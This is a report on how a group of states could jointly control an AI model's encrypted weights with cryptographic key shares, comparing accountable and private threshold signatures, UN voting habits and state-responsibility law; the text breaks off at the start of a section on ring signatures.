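# Secret ballots and accountability when states authorize actions with cryptographic key shares

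## How a state votes by using a key share, and who sees it

Threshold cryptography divides control of a secret key among several parties so that only a large enough group of them can use the key. Holders of Bitcoin use a simple form of it to require several approvals for a payment, and some online elections use it so that no single official can open the ballots. A group of states could use it to govern an AI model together. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. If the states keep the weights encrypted and divide the decryption key among themselves, no government can run the model without help from the others.

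A state votes for a request by applying its key share to it. Everyone in the room can see a delegate raise a hand, but the designers of a key-share system choose who can see the votes. They could let the whole world see which states agreed, or no one outside the group, and the treaty that sets up the system must specify which.

This report uses the example of an imagined joint AI lab with 15 member states. Each state holds one key share, which is a secret value, and the weights stay locked until nine states, the threshold, apply their shares. The states whose shares produce a given authorization are its signing set. In a variant of the lab, five members are veto holders, and no authorization is possible unless all five take part. No such lab exists, but there are proposals to give quorums of states control over AI hardware.

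### Sharing a key

The standard way to divide a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in a polynomial. For example, suppose the key is 7 and three states hold shares, with a threshold of two. The states (or a dealer they trust) pick a random multiplier, say 3, and form f(x) = 7 + 3x, working modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. State 1 receives f(1) = 10, State 2 receives f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, and State 3 receives f(3) = 16, which leaves 5. No state receives f(0) = 7, which is the key.

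Two points determine a straight line, so any two states can find the key, which is the line's value at x = 0. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. States 1 and 2 subtract this change from State 1's share and get 10 − 3 = 7. States 2 and 3 find a change of 5 − 2 = 3, subtract it twice from State 2's share, and get 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. States 1 and 3 also get 7. A single state learns nothing about the key from its own share. For State 1, which holds 10, every key from 0 to 10 remains possible, because each key has exactly one multiplier that gives 10 at x = 1.

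All three pairs recover the same 7, so no one can tell from the 7 which pair produced it. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) observes that this is true of threshold signatures in general, because once the signers have in effect reconstructed the polynomial, no one can tell which points they used. The example lab would need a polynomial of degree eight, which nine points fix, and a prime of about 77 digits in place of 11. There are 5,005 ways to choose nine states out of 15, and all of them lead to the same key.

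### Signing and decrypting with shares

A digital signature is a value attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. When nine states sign together, each applies its share of the key to the message to produce a partial signature. A combiner, which may be a person or a machine, joins the partial signatures into one signature. By applying their shares separately, the states avoid rebuilding the key in one place, which would let whoever held it act alone from then on.

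In the toy example, suppose that signing a certain message means multiplying the key, 7, by 4. The correct result is 28, which leaves 6 after division by 11. States 1 and 2 can write the key as 2 × 10 − 1 × 2, where the weights 2 and −1 depend only on which two states are taking part. State 1 multiplies its own term by 4 and gets 80, which leaves 3. State 2 gets −8, which also leaves 3. The combiner adds the two parts and gets 6, without anyone having computed the key. If States 2 and 3 sign instead, their parts are 2 and 4, and the total is again 6. (A real scheme also masks each part with random numbers, because otherwise anyone could divide 6 by 4 and recover the key.) The finished signature therefore does not reveal which states signed, but the combiner knows because it received each part from the state that sent it.

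States can also use their shares to decrypt in much the same way, with each state applying its share to the encrypted file and a combiner joining the results. The choice between signing and decrypting affects what record the lab has afterward. A signature applies to a specific message, such as an order to run one named test. A locked machine that holds the weights can check the signature before acting, and the signature remains as proof that enough states approved the order. Decryption produces the weights with no record of what the states meant to authorize, so a lab that relied on it would have to keep a separate log.

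All this assumes that nobody can work out the secret key from the public one, an assumption that now looks weaker. The practical schemes in the literature on visible and hidden signers mostly build on Schnorr signatures, which engineers now usually run on elliptic curves of about 256 bits. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies have not said which algorithms they mean (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the official guidance that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI,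 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

The sharing would survive such a break, because a state with too few shares has nothing to compute from, but the signature would not. Someone who could derive the key could forge an authorization without any state's consent, and it would no longer make sense to ask who had voted for it. A lab meant to last for decades would want methods that resist both new mathematics and quantum computers. Threshold versions of these exist, but Cini, Lai and Woo write in an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, IACR (2025), that existing encryption schemes of this kind either produce large decryption shares or have security proofs only against weakened attackers. The size problem grows with the number of parties, so it would be smaller for 15 states than for a large network.

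### Who might learn how a state voted

The terms "secret" and "public" are too imprecise for this kind of vote, because several audiences might learn of it and they do not all learn the same things.

The public sees at most the finished signature, if the lab publishes it. Other member states often see more. In the toy example, State 1 could not compute its part without knowing whether its partner was State 2 or State 3. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, also allows for schemes in which each signer receives the list of its co-signers. A system can leave the weights to the combiner, but hiding a vote from other member states takes deliberate design, even if the signature reveals nothing to the public.

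The combiner usually learns everything. Boneh and Komlo simply trust it with the threshold and the signing set. In a treaty organization the job would probably fall to the secretariat, whose staff are nationals of member states, and some will go back to work for those states. If 11 states send partial signatures and nine are enough, the combiner may also get to decide which two to leave out. Micali and colleagues discuss a design in which a "clerk" assembles the group from whatever signatures come in, and they warn that a dishonest clerk could protect some signers. A member who wants a document to pass but would rather not answer for it sends her signature, and the clerk includes it only if the document would otherwise fail. Their own scheme prevents this by making the signers fix the group in advance. A lab that let its secretariat choose the group would have to trust it not to do such favours.

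The state's own parliament is also outside the system, like the rest of the public, but it has a stronger claim to know the state's vote than the public of another country does, because it is supposed to hold that government to account. It does not need to know how the other 14 states voted. A harder question is whether a government can satisfy its parliament about its vote without also satisfying a foreign power that has threatened or paid it. The answer depends on whether the system leaves the state with a receipt, meaning evidence that proves its vote to someone else.

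### What an unused share means

A used share means the state voted yes, unless someone stole the share. An unused share is much harder to interpret. The state may have opposed the request, abstained, or lost its key. Its delegate may have been ill, or its ministry may not have answered in time. The state may also have voted yes and had its partial signature left out because the combiner had more than it needed.

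A key share can be lost, as happened to the IACR, the professional association of cryptographers, in November 2025. It had held its annual election on Helios, an online voting system, and split the key to the results among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt them. One trustee lost his share. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could now recover the result. The association voided the election and changed the rule for the new one so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the results, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025).

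According to heise online's *WTF*, the election page showed which trustees had supplied their key shares, so outsiders could see that one was missing. DIGIT reported that two trustees had supplied theirs and the third had not. The page could not show why, and it would have looked the same if the trustee had withheld the share to suppress the result. Readers had only the association's word that this was an accident, and they believed it. Governments may not believe each other in the same situation. A state could refuse to use its share and claim that it had lost the key, and a state that really had lost its key could be suspected of refusing.

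The threshold determines how much such a gap matters. The example lab can lose six shares and still act. In the variant with veto holders, losing any one of their five shares stops everything, as one lost share did for the cryptographers, and the loss looks like a veto. A lower threshold tolerates more lost shares but makes collusion easier. The association had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to open individual votes, which a two-of-three threshold allows.

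### Voting habits from the United Nations

Governments would bring habits from other treaty bodies to such a lab, and the rules of procedure of the United Nations General Assembly are a good guide to those habits. Under rule 87, the Assembly normally votes by show of hands or by standing, but any representative may request a roll-call vote, which records each state's choice under its name. The president draws a state's name by lot, and delegations answer yes, no or abstention in English alphabetical order, starting with that state. When the Assembly votes by machine, a recorded vote replaces the roll-call and lists each state's choice without names being called. A show of hands without a roll-call already reveals more to the other delegates than to readers of the record, because delegates can see how each state voted but the record lists no names.

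Elections, by contrast, are all held by secret ballot under rule 92. Rule 103 extends this to the election of committee officers, though a committee may decide otherwise when there is only one candidate. Under rule 141, the Assembly votes on the appointment of the Secretary-General by secret ballot in a private meeting. Rule 88 lets the president allow members to explain their votes, except after a secret ballot. Money and favour are at stake in these contests. Global Issues' *When UN Elections Were Once Tainted by Trade-Offs, Cheque Book Diplomacy* (2026) describes campaigns of the 1960s and 70s in which richer states promised poorer ones aid with heavy conditions attached.

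UN rules provide for secret ballots only in elections, but UN bodies have also used them for other decisions, according to a United Nations legal memorandum of December 1977. Its examples were the votes on the headquarters of the industrial development organization UNIDO, the seat of the secretariat of the trade body UNCTAD, and the venue for a session of the Law of the Sea conference. All of these were choices of a place, and each time the members had generally agreed to the secrecy. Under the memorandum's advice, if there was no such agreement, the Assembly could impose a secret ballot by majority vote but a committee could not. A decision to run or release an AI model looks more like a resolution than like the choice of a city, so UN habit alone would probably favour an open vote.

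Key shares fit neither practice exactly. In a roll-call vote a state can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but it can use a key share only to approve, so a government that wants its refusal on record has to announce it some other way. Abstentions also count differently. Under rule 86, members who abstain count as not voting. If eight of 15 states were in favour, three against and four abstained, the proposal would have eight of the 11 votes cast, enough even for the two-thirds majority that the Assembly requires on important questions. At the example lab it would fall one share short of the nine required, because abstaining has the same effect as refusing. The 1977 memorandum describes a UN rule closer to the lab's threshold. When members decide by correspondence to move an Assembly session, the rules require a majority of the whole membership, because without a meeting there is no quorum to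 measure against.

### Four positions

The lab could use an accountable signature, which lets anyone identify and verify every state that authorized an action. It could instead use a private threshold signature, which shows outsiders only that enough states took part. A threshold, accountable and private signature (TAPS) would hide the states' names from the public but let the holder of a separate tracing key recover them later. Or the lab could hold a separate ballot first, and the states would then use their key shares to carry out the result.

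## The case for naming every state that authorizes

Suppose the example lab authorizes a test in which its model attacks computer systems, and the attack spreads to a hospital network in a non-member country. With a private threshold signature, that country's government could learn that at least nine of the 15 member states had agreed to the test, but not which ones. All 15 could deny having agreed. Up to six would be telling the truth, but no outsider could tell which. With an accountable signature, the government would learn the names of at least nine states that agreed, and a named state could deny its part only by claiming that someone had stolen its key.

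Micali and colleagues argue that anonymity also changes what people are willing to sign. They imagine senior officers of a company who could enrich themselves by approving the sale of its assets, and they predict that such sales would become more frequent if mathematics guaranteed that nobody could identify the signers. They offer no data for this claim about incentives, which concerns officers who steal from their employer. Campaigners have made a similar case against secret ballots among governments under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. A government may also have an honest reason to want secrecy, such as fear that a powerful state will punish it for its vote.

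Naming the states that authorize an action is useful even when none of them has misbehaved. Micali and colleagues give the example of a certification authority that vouches for public keys and is spread over several servers. If a false certificate turns up, the operator needs to know which servers an attacker has taken over. Similarly, a member state that found its name under an order it had never approved would know that someone had stolen its key. With a private signature, the theft could go unnoticed for years.

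Accountable threshold signatures are already widely used in finance, according to *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* by Boneh, Partap and Rotem. *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*, by Boneh, Partap and Waters, describes how parties that sign a rogue message on some blockchains lose money they have deposited.

With an accountable signature, members of a state's parliament could also check whether their government had authorized the test, instead of relying on the minister's account. But a missing name would not prove that the government had refused.

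### What the law makes of a vote

The nine names might still be of little use to the injured government in court. In 2011, the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organizations. These articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) commends them to governments but leaves open whether states will ever adopt them as one. Article 58 covers a state that helps an organization commit a wrongful act, and Article 59 covers a state that directs and controls the organization in committing one. Both contain an exemption under which an act by a member state in accordance with the organization's rules does not "as such" make that state responsible. If the lab's treaty made using a key the way to vote, a yes vote would probably fall under this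 exemption.

China had proposed a rule much closer to what advocates of naming want, under which the members that voted for a decision or carried it out would bear responsibility for it. The commission's rapporteur, Giorgio Gaja, declined to adopt it. In his *Fourth report on responsibility of international organizations* (2006), he wrote that a distinction between states that vote in favour and the others "would not always be warranted", and that the risk of incurring responsibility would make consensus harder to reach. He also quoted the jurist Rosalyn Higgins's warning that members who know they may be liable will intervene in virtually every decision.

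The *Summary record of the 2892nd meeting* (2006) shows that members of the International Law Commission disagreed about this. Paula Escarameia wanted a state's position at the time of the decision to count, because she thought it unfair to blame a state that had done everything it could to stop the act. Alain Pellet was completely opposed. He said that states that join an organization accept its existence and are bound by its acts, and that relying on how each one voted would amount to denying that the organization exists. John Dugard pointed out that an injured state cannot sue an organization before the International Court of Justice, so it may need to sue a member instead. But he too thought China's test unsatisfactory, and suggested asking which state had been behind the wrongful act or had consistently supported it.

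Pellet's view is closer to the final articles, but they leave several uses for a list of names. According to the commentary in the commission's yearbook, a state that follows an organization's rules must still meet its own obligations, which may cover what it does inside the organization. If a member of the lab had promised in another treaty never to help develop cyberweapons, its signature on the order would be evidence that it broke the promise. Under article 61, a state is also responsible if it gets around one of its obligations by causing an organization to do what the state itself may not. Causation would be easier to argue if exactly nine states had signed than if 11 had, because the order needed nine signatures and could have passed without any one of the 11.

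Under the commentary, borderline cases depend on facts such as the size of the membership and the nature of a state's involvement. Each member of a 15-member lab with a high threshold has more influence than it would have in the United Nations. According to the United Nations record of the commission's next meeting, a state suspected of controlling an organization will often argue that it merely followed the rules of procedure. One signature would do little to rebut that argument, but several years of named signatures could show the consistent support that Dugard had in mind.

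The member states could also write a rule like China's into the lab's own treaty. Article 62 makes a member responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party, and Gaja notes that when only some members accept, only those members are responsible. An organization's founding document does not by itself give non-members a claim, so the treaty would have to grant them one expressly. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects is a partial precedent. If an organization has not paid the compensation it owes within six months, the claimant can turn to the members that are parties to the convention, however they voted. A lab that made only the signers liable would need an accountable signature to identify them, and governments might become reluctant to sign anything, which is the risk Gaja described.

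### Why a list of names is not enough

States cannot reliably identify the signers just by writing their names into the message and then making an ordinary threshold signature on it. Micali and colleagues explain that the signature proves only that enough states used their shares, so the real signers can write down any names and frame states that took no part. If three of six parties must sign, a, b and c could sign and claim to be d, e and f.

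In the example lab, a list of nine names must include at least three real signers, because any two groups of nine out of 15 share at least three members. The nine real signers could still list all six states that refused and three of their own, and no outsider could tell which three names were genuine. In the variant with five veto holders, everyone would know that those five had taken part, but the other four names could all be false.

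### Separate keys and separate signatures

Framing becomes impossible if each state has its own signing key instead of a share in a common key. Micali and colleagues define an accountable-subgroup multisignature as a self-contained proof that identifies the members of the signing set, S, and shows that each of them endorsed the message, M. Anyone can check the proof without relying on a trusted third party. They begin with a "basic solution" that meets the definition without new mathematics. Each state in S signs the pair (M, S) with its own key, and the joint signature is the collection of these signatures.

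Because the signing set S is part of what each state signs, every signer knows beforehand which states will share responsibility with it. Nobody can take its signature from one group's document and attach it to another's. If any state named in S fails to sign, the whole signature is invalid.

The scheme also gives the lab what Micali and colleagues call flexibility. Any subgroup can sign, and whoever checks the signature decides whether that subgroup is sufficient. A company could require either the chief executive or three senior vice presidents. The lab's locked machine could require nine states to sign for a test and 12 for a release, or require all five veto holders, and the states would not need new keys. However, the threshold would then be a rule in the machine's software, which someone might alter. By contrast, when the states share a decryption key, mathematics alone prevents eight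 of them from using it.

The security definition assumes an attacker that can read, change or block every message between the states and take over any state at any time. It can also give states false information while they create their keys, and ask honest states to sign any message with any partners. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message M by a group S that includes an honest state it never asked to sign M with that group. The scheme is secure if the chance of this shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as k increases, where k is the security parameter that governs the length of the keys. With a secure scheme, 14 states in the example lab could not work together to put the fifteenth state's name on an order. The definition does not guarantee that a signature will be completed, since any state in S can stop it by ceasing to respond. If the states broadcast their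 messages to each other, they can at least identify the one that stalled and try again without it.

### One joint signature in three rounds

The basic solution produces as many signatures as there are signers. Micali and colleagues compress them into one, using Claus Schnorr's signature scheme. The states first agree on two large primes, p and q, where p = 2q + 1. They also agree on a number g whose powers, when reduced to their remainders after division by p, repeat every q steps. Each state picks a secret s and publishes I = gˢ. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that nobody can compute s from I.

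In a small example with p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, State 1 picks the secret 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. State 2 picks the secret 7 and publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

Anyone who checks a joint signature multiplies the signers' public keys together, which a dishonest state can exploit if it publishes its key last. The other two states' keys, 8 and 13, multiply to 104, which leaves 12 when divided by 23. Suppose State 3 picks the secret 5. Its honest public key would be 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, but it publishes 18 instead. The product of all three keys is then 12 × 18 = 216, which also leaves 9, so State 3 can sign on behalf of all three states using only its own secret.

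To prevent this, every state must prove that it knows the secret behind its public key. State 3 could not do this with realistic numbers, because the secret behind its false key depends on the secrets of the other two. Each state publishes gʳ for a random r alongside its key. A hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number, converts the full list of published values into a challenge e. Each state replies with y = es + r, and all the others check that gʸ equals gʳ × Iᵉ. In the scheme by Micali and colleagues, each state then computes a hash tree over the approved keys, so that someone checking a signature later can confirm that all the signers' keys come from the same list without having to download the list. For 15 states, the treaty could print the list in an annex instead.

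Signing takes three rounds:

1. Each signer picks a new random number r and sends gʳ to the combiner. State 1 picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16. State 2 picks 9 and sends 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6.
2. The combiner multiplies these values to get X and sends X to all the signers. Here 16 × 6 = 96, which leaves 4.
3. Each signer hashes X, M and S together to get a challenge e, and sends the combiner es + r, keeping only the remainder after division by q. If e is 4, State 1 computes 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, which leaves 5, and State 2 computes 4 × 7 + 9 = 37, which leaves 4. The combiner adds the replies to get y = 9.

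The finished signature is the pair (X, y), here (4, 9). To verify it, anyone can multiply the public keys of the states in S to get I, recompute e, and check that

gʸ = X × Iᵉ (modulo p).

On the left, 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 6. On the right, 12⁴ leaves 13, and 4 × 13 = 52 also leaves 6. The two sides agree because each is g raised to the same power, the sum of the signers' random numbers plus e times the sum of their secrets. Suppose someone replaced State 2's name with that of State 3, whose honest key is 9. Even if the challenge stayed the same, the product of the keys would leave 3 and the right side would leave 2 instead of 6. In practice the challenge would change too, because the signers include S in the hash.

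The security proof holds only if no state begins a new signature before it has finished or abandoned the last one. Two groups can sign at the same time if they share no members, but any two groups of nine out of 15 states overlap. The lab would therefore have to handle its requests one at a time, which should not be a burden for decisions this important.

### Aggregated signatures and their size

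Later schemes do away with the rounds. In a BLS signature, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, each state turns the message into a point on an elliptic curve and applies its secret to that point. Anyone can then multiply the separate signatures into one, without the signers' help, and attach a list of who signed. The verifier multiplies the public keys of the listed states and checks the result against the combined signature using a pairing, a function that can compare the hidden exponents without revealing them. As with the Schnorr scheme, the states must guard against keys that a dishonest member chooses to cancel out the others.

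The table gives typical sizes when nine of 15 states sign. The Schnorr figures assume a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the BLS figure assumes the widely used curve BLS12-381. The table uses the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. In each case the list of signers adds two bytes, because it needs only one bit per state.

| Method | Signature size | Can the combiner leave out a signer afterwards? |
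|---|---|---|
| Nine separate Schnorr signatures on (M, S) | 576 bytes | No |
| Joint Schnorr signature of Micali and colleagues | 64 bytes | No |
| Aggregated BLS signature on M | 48 bytes | Yes |
| Nine separate ML-DSA signatures on (M, S) | 21,780 bytes | No |

Compression would save the lab only about 500 bytes per decision, though it matters to a blockchain with thousands of signers. Even the quantum-resistant signatures would fit in a file smaller than most photographs. Boneh and colleagues reduce what the verifier must store from one public key per member to a single short key, which also helps a large network but would save very little with 15 states.

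Plain separate signatures are also harder to get wrong. Ağırtaş and Yayla (2022), in *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup*, proposed a compact scheme that checks a signature in under two milliseconds for groups of up to 256. In a November 2026 revision, they reported that their first version's group setup was insecure against members who choose their keys dishonestly, and added further proofs to fix it. Separate signatures need no such joint setup. They also work with any ordinary signature scheme, so the lab could abandon elliptic curves without waiting for an efficient threshold version of their replacement. For a group this small, the basic solution of 2001 is probably best.

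### Willing states that the record omits

A valid accountable signature names only states that signed, but it may omit some that did. A clerk might drop surplus signatures as a favour, and Micali and colleagues call such a clerk a "guardian angel". A minister from a protected state could then truthfully tell parliament that the country's name is not on the order. If the clerk keeps only nine of 11 signatures, each of those nine states also appears to have cast a decisive vote. A state left out against its will can publish its own signature, but a state that wanted the favour will keep quiet.

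BLS aggregation makes it easy for the clerk to do a willing state the favour of leaving it off the list, because the clerk can choose the signing set after the signatures arrive. Signing the pair (M, S) prevents this, but the states can still arrange the same thing among themselves. If 11 are willing, they can agree on a list of nine and leave off the other two.

A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring every member to answer every request by a deadline, on a public board that the clerk does not control. Separate keys make this possible because a state can sign a refusal or an abstention with its own key, which it cannot do with a key share. The record would then be a full, signed roll-call vote. It would at least show which states missed the deadline, although governments could still bargain in private over which of them would vote yes.

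### States that decrypt in private

An accountable signature identifies the states behind an order only if they need that order to get what they want. If the member states hold shares of a decryption key and also have copies of the encrypted weights, nine of them could decrypt the weights in private without signing an order. They could not easily claim the legal exemption for acts that follow the organization's rules, but nobody would know which states to accuse.

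Cryptographers have studied the related problem of holders selling their shares. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a buyer who offers $100 to each server that holds a share of a client's secret. The servers submit their shares in a form designed to remove anything that could identify the seller, and the buyer has a program that recovers the secret from enough of these submissions. With Shamir's method, the client could not prove in court which servers sold their shares, because the client dealt out the shares, knows all of them, and could have forged the evidence.

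In Goyal and colleagues' scheme, each share has two parts. Only the holder knows the first part, so a dishonest dealer cannot fabricate evidence against an innocent holder. The second part is a share of another secret that only the dealer knows, which allows the dealer to trace a seller. One procedure produces the evidence and another lets a judge check it. To use them, the client must obtain the buyer's program and what the sellers submitted, perhaps because the buyer was working undercover or the police seized the material. The scheme does not cover sellers who run a joint private computation with the buyer, which Goyal and colleagues leave to future work. They present tracing as a deterrent and do not claim that it is foolproof.

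Later schemes need less evidence. In *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), Boneh, Partap and Rotem model a group smaller than the threshold that offers its shares for sale. Hoffmann, in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, describes the product as a box that contains some leaked shares and outputs the secret once the buyer supplies the rest. Six members of the lab could sell a box that needs three more shares. Farràs and Guiot (2025) explain in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* that the investigator can trace the box to at least one seller by running it, without looking inside. They extend the method beyond simple thresholds, and Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) cover every rule that combines members' shares with "and" and "or", which would include the variant with veto holders. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) object that the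 earlier schemes assume all the shares are valid, which rival governments might not take on trust.

None of this helps once nine states of the lab pool their shares, because they can then recover the key themselves. Goyal and colleagues say that tracing the shares becomes meaningless at that point. Boneh, Partap and Rotem address this case for decryption in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. They point out that in existing systems a quorum can sell a decryption key without risk, because the key doesn't reveal who the members are. With their system, an investigator can trace a decoder, a program that decrypts files locked with the common key, to some of the members who built it. The investigator only has to run the decoder on chosen files and study its output.

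However, as Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) note in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, only an authority with a secret tracing key can trace in that scheme. The lab would have to decide whom to trust with that key, as it would with a TAPS. In *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) study how to identify many of the culprits, since catching one of nine states might only give the others a scapegoat.

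Even perfect tracing of decoders would miss the simplest betrayal, in which nine states decrypt the weights once, delete the program they used, and keep the weights. The weights are identical whichever nine states unlocked them, so no one could tell from a copy which states were responsible. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in pay television, where a subscriber who decrypts a broadcast and streams it anonymously leaves nothing to trace. Tracing would deter states from selling a decoder that could unlock each new version of the model, but not from copying one version.

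The better protection is to keep the only copies of the encrypted weights on the guarded machine, so the states have nothing to decrypt without access to it. Even nine states with valid shares would need that access, which the machine can block until it has received their signatures. The lab would then depend on the machine's physical security, and on nobody having copied the encrypted file before it was stored there.

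## The case for hiding how each state voted

In April 2017, the UN's Economic and Social Council elected Saudi Arabia to the Commission on the Status of Women by secret ballot, with 47 of the council's 54 members in favour. Ireland chaired the commission at the time, and the Irish foreign minister, Charles Flanagan, refused to say how his country had voted. In *Statement by Minister Flanagan on Ireland and the UN Commission* (Human Rights Voices, 2017), he cites a convention that UN members do not publicly disclose their votes in any election. There can be more than 20 such elections a year.

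Shane Cassells, a member of the Irish parliament, then asked in writing how Ireland had voted and why (Oireachtas, *United Nations*, 2017). In its published reply, the government defended secrecy, warning that disclosure "could seriously damage bilateral relations between States" and would probably put smaller states at a serious disadvantage. It limited this argument to elections, noting that countries vote on UN resolutions in public, so their policy positions are transparent.

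A convention of secrecy protects a state only if other states keep it too. If every country that had voted for Saudi Arabia said so, the Saudis would suspect the countries that stayed silent. A government that wants to keep its vote secret therefore has a reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

Zhihua Zhou, an official in China's forestry administration, and colleagues Zeng and Jin make a similar argument about CITES, the endangered species treaty, in *Comparing research on rules of procedures and the voting rules* (2025). They examine votes since 1997 on changes to the treaty's lists of protected species. They find that the two-thirds majority needed for substantive decisions strengthens blocs such as the European Union and makes it hard for non-allied countries to get what they want. They call secret ballots "vital" for protecting small and medium-sized countries and recommend keeping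 them. Totals from secret ballots cannot confirm that they protect small countries, because the totals do not show how those countries voted.

In the example lab, seven allies could block any request if all of them refused. If votes were visible, an ally that wanted to approve a request would have to defy the other six openly. If votes were hidden, the other six would know only that one of the seven had approved.

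### How secrecy weakens threats and bribes

Suppose a powerful state warns a member of the lab that it will cancel a trade deal if the member approves a certain test. If votes are visible, the member can save the deal by refusing. If votes are hidden, the powerful state can still cancel the deal out of suspicion, but its decision can't depend on how the member actually voted, so the member might as well vote as it thinks best. Secrecy also weakens bribes, since the member can take the money and vote the other way, and a buyer who expects this has little reason to pay.

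*Design of Anonymous Endorsement System in Hyperledger Fabric* (Mazumdar and Ruj, 2018) applies this reasoning to digital signatures. Hyperledger Fabric is blockchain software for groups of organizations, in which members normally approve transactions under their own names. Mazumdar and Ruj imagine the World Bank using it to vote on funds for a developing country that is on hostile terms with influential rich ones. They expect visible approvals to bias the result towards the donors. The lab's situation is similar because the countries whose reaction a voter fears are members themselves, so hiding votes only from the public would not protect the voter from them.

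The argument also assumes that a state cannot prove how it voted and that the result does not reveal its vote. Secrecy does not stop a buyer from paying for the outcome instead of for a vote.

It is hard to establish how common bribery is among governments. The Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay quotes Ivonne Higuero, the head of the CITES secretariat, as saying that there is always a lot of talk about vote-buying but that she has never seen any proof. That is only mildly reassuring, because a secret ballot hides each state's vote from investigators as well as from buyers. It also helps a government that has taken a bribe, since its own citizens cannot see how it voted.

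### One signature from any nine states

A private threshold signature can use the same BLS method as an aggregated one, except that the states hold shares of one secret key, s, instead of separate keys. State i holds the share sᵢ. To sign an order, m:

1. Each state that approves hashes the order to a point on an elliptic curve, H(m), and sends the combiner H(m) raised to the power sᵢ.
2. The combiner works out an interpolation weight, λᵢ, for each state that took part, so that the sum of all the λᵢsᵢ is s.
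3. The combiner raises each part to its weight and multiplies the results. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is H(m)ˢ, which is the signature.

The small numbers from earlier illustrate this. The key is 7, the threshold is two, and States 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 10, 2 and 5. Remainders after division by 23 stand in for the curve. Suppose the order hashes to 3. State 1 sends 8, the remainder of 3¹⁰, and State 2 sends 3² = 9. Their weights are 2 and −1, so the combiner squares 8, which leaves 18, and divides by 9. Dividing by 9 here is the same as multiplying by 18, because 9 × 18 leaves 1. The result is 18 × 18 = 324, which leaves 2.

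If States 2 and 3 sign instead, State 2 again sends 9 and State 3 sends 3⁵, which leaves 13. The weights are now 3 and −2. The cube of 9 leaves 16, the square of 13 leaves 8, and dividing 16 by 8 gives 2. Both pairs produce the same signature, which someone holding the whole key would also get from 3⁷.

The signature contains no information about which states made it, so the secrecy does not depend on any hard mathematical problem. Even someone who broke the elliptic-curve cryptography could not learn from an old signature which states had approved the order.

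Organizations also use such signatures for reasons unrelated to voting. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a company that divides a web server's key among several machines and does not want attackers to learn how many machines they must break into or which are online. The same property is a defect for auditors. In *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, Poelstra (2015) calls these signatures "signer indistinguishable" and considers them unsuitable for an escrowed Bitcoin payment, where it may matter legally whether the escrow agent took part.

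### What the combiner and the co-signers learn

State 2 sent the same number, 9, in both examples, but the combiner had to give it a weight of −1 when State 1 was the other signer and a weight of 3 when State 3 was. Mazumdar and Ruj point out that the combiner cannot calculate these weights without knowing who signed. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, a paper from November 2026, also relies on a trusted combiner to keep the signers anonymous. Anyone who has one of the parts can also usually match it to the public key of the state that made it.

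The lab could reduce this risk by programming the locked machine to combine the parts and then delete them. The states would then have to trust whoever built and maintained the machine, but they already rely on it to guard the weights.

With BLS, a state does not need to know which other states are signing. FROST, a widely used threshold version of Schnorr's signature, does require this. The specification by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, has two rounds. In the first, each signer picks two random numbers, d and e, and sends commitments to them to the combiner, which FROST calls the Coordinator. In the second, the Coordinator sends every signer the message and a list of all the signers with their commitments. Each signer replies with

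z = d + eρ + λsc,

where s is its key share, λ its interpolation weight, ρ a factor that ties its reply to this particular list and message, and c the challenge that appears in any Schnorr signature. A signer needs the list to compute ρ, λ and c.

At the example lab, each of the nine signers would therefore learn the names of the other eight. If the secretariat used the first round to find out which states were willing, a hostile member could join that round, read the list of supporters, and then decline to sign.

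Connolly and colleagues allow FROST messages to travel over a public channel, as long as the signers can authenticate them, because reading them does not help a forger. But an eavesdropper who read them would learn how states voted. Connolly and colleagues explicitly exclude protecting this kind of information from FROST's goals and leave it to a separate communication channel. The states can also do without a Coordinator, but then each signer sends its messages to all the others, so more parties learn who took part.

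### Hiding signers from insiders

A ring signature can hide a signer even from the combiner. Given a list of public keys, called the ring, it proves that the holder of one of them signed a message, without showing which one. *Count Me In!*, by Aranha, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, describes a version that would work as follows for the lab's 15 members.

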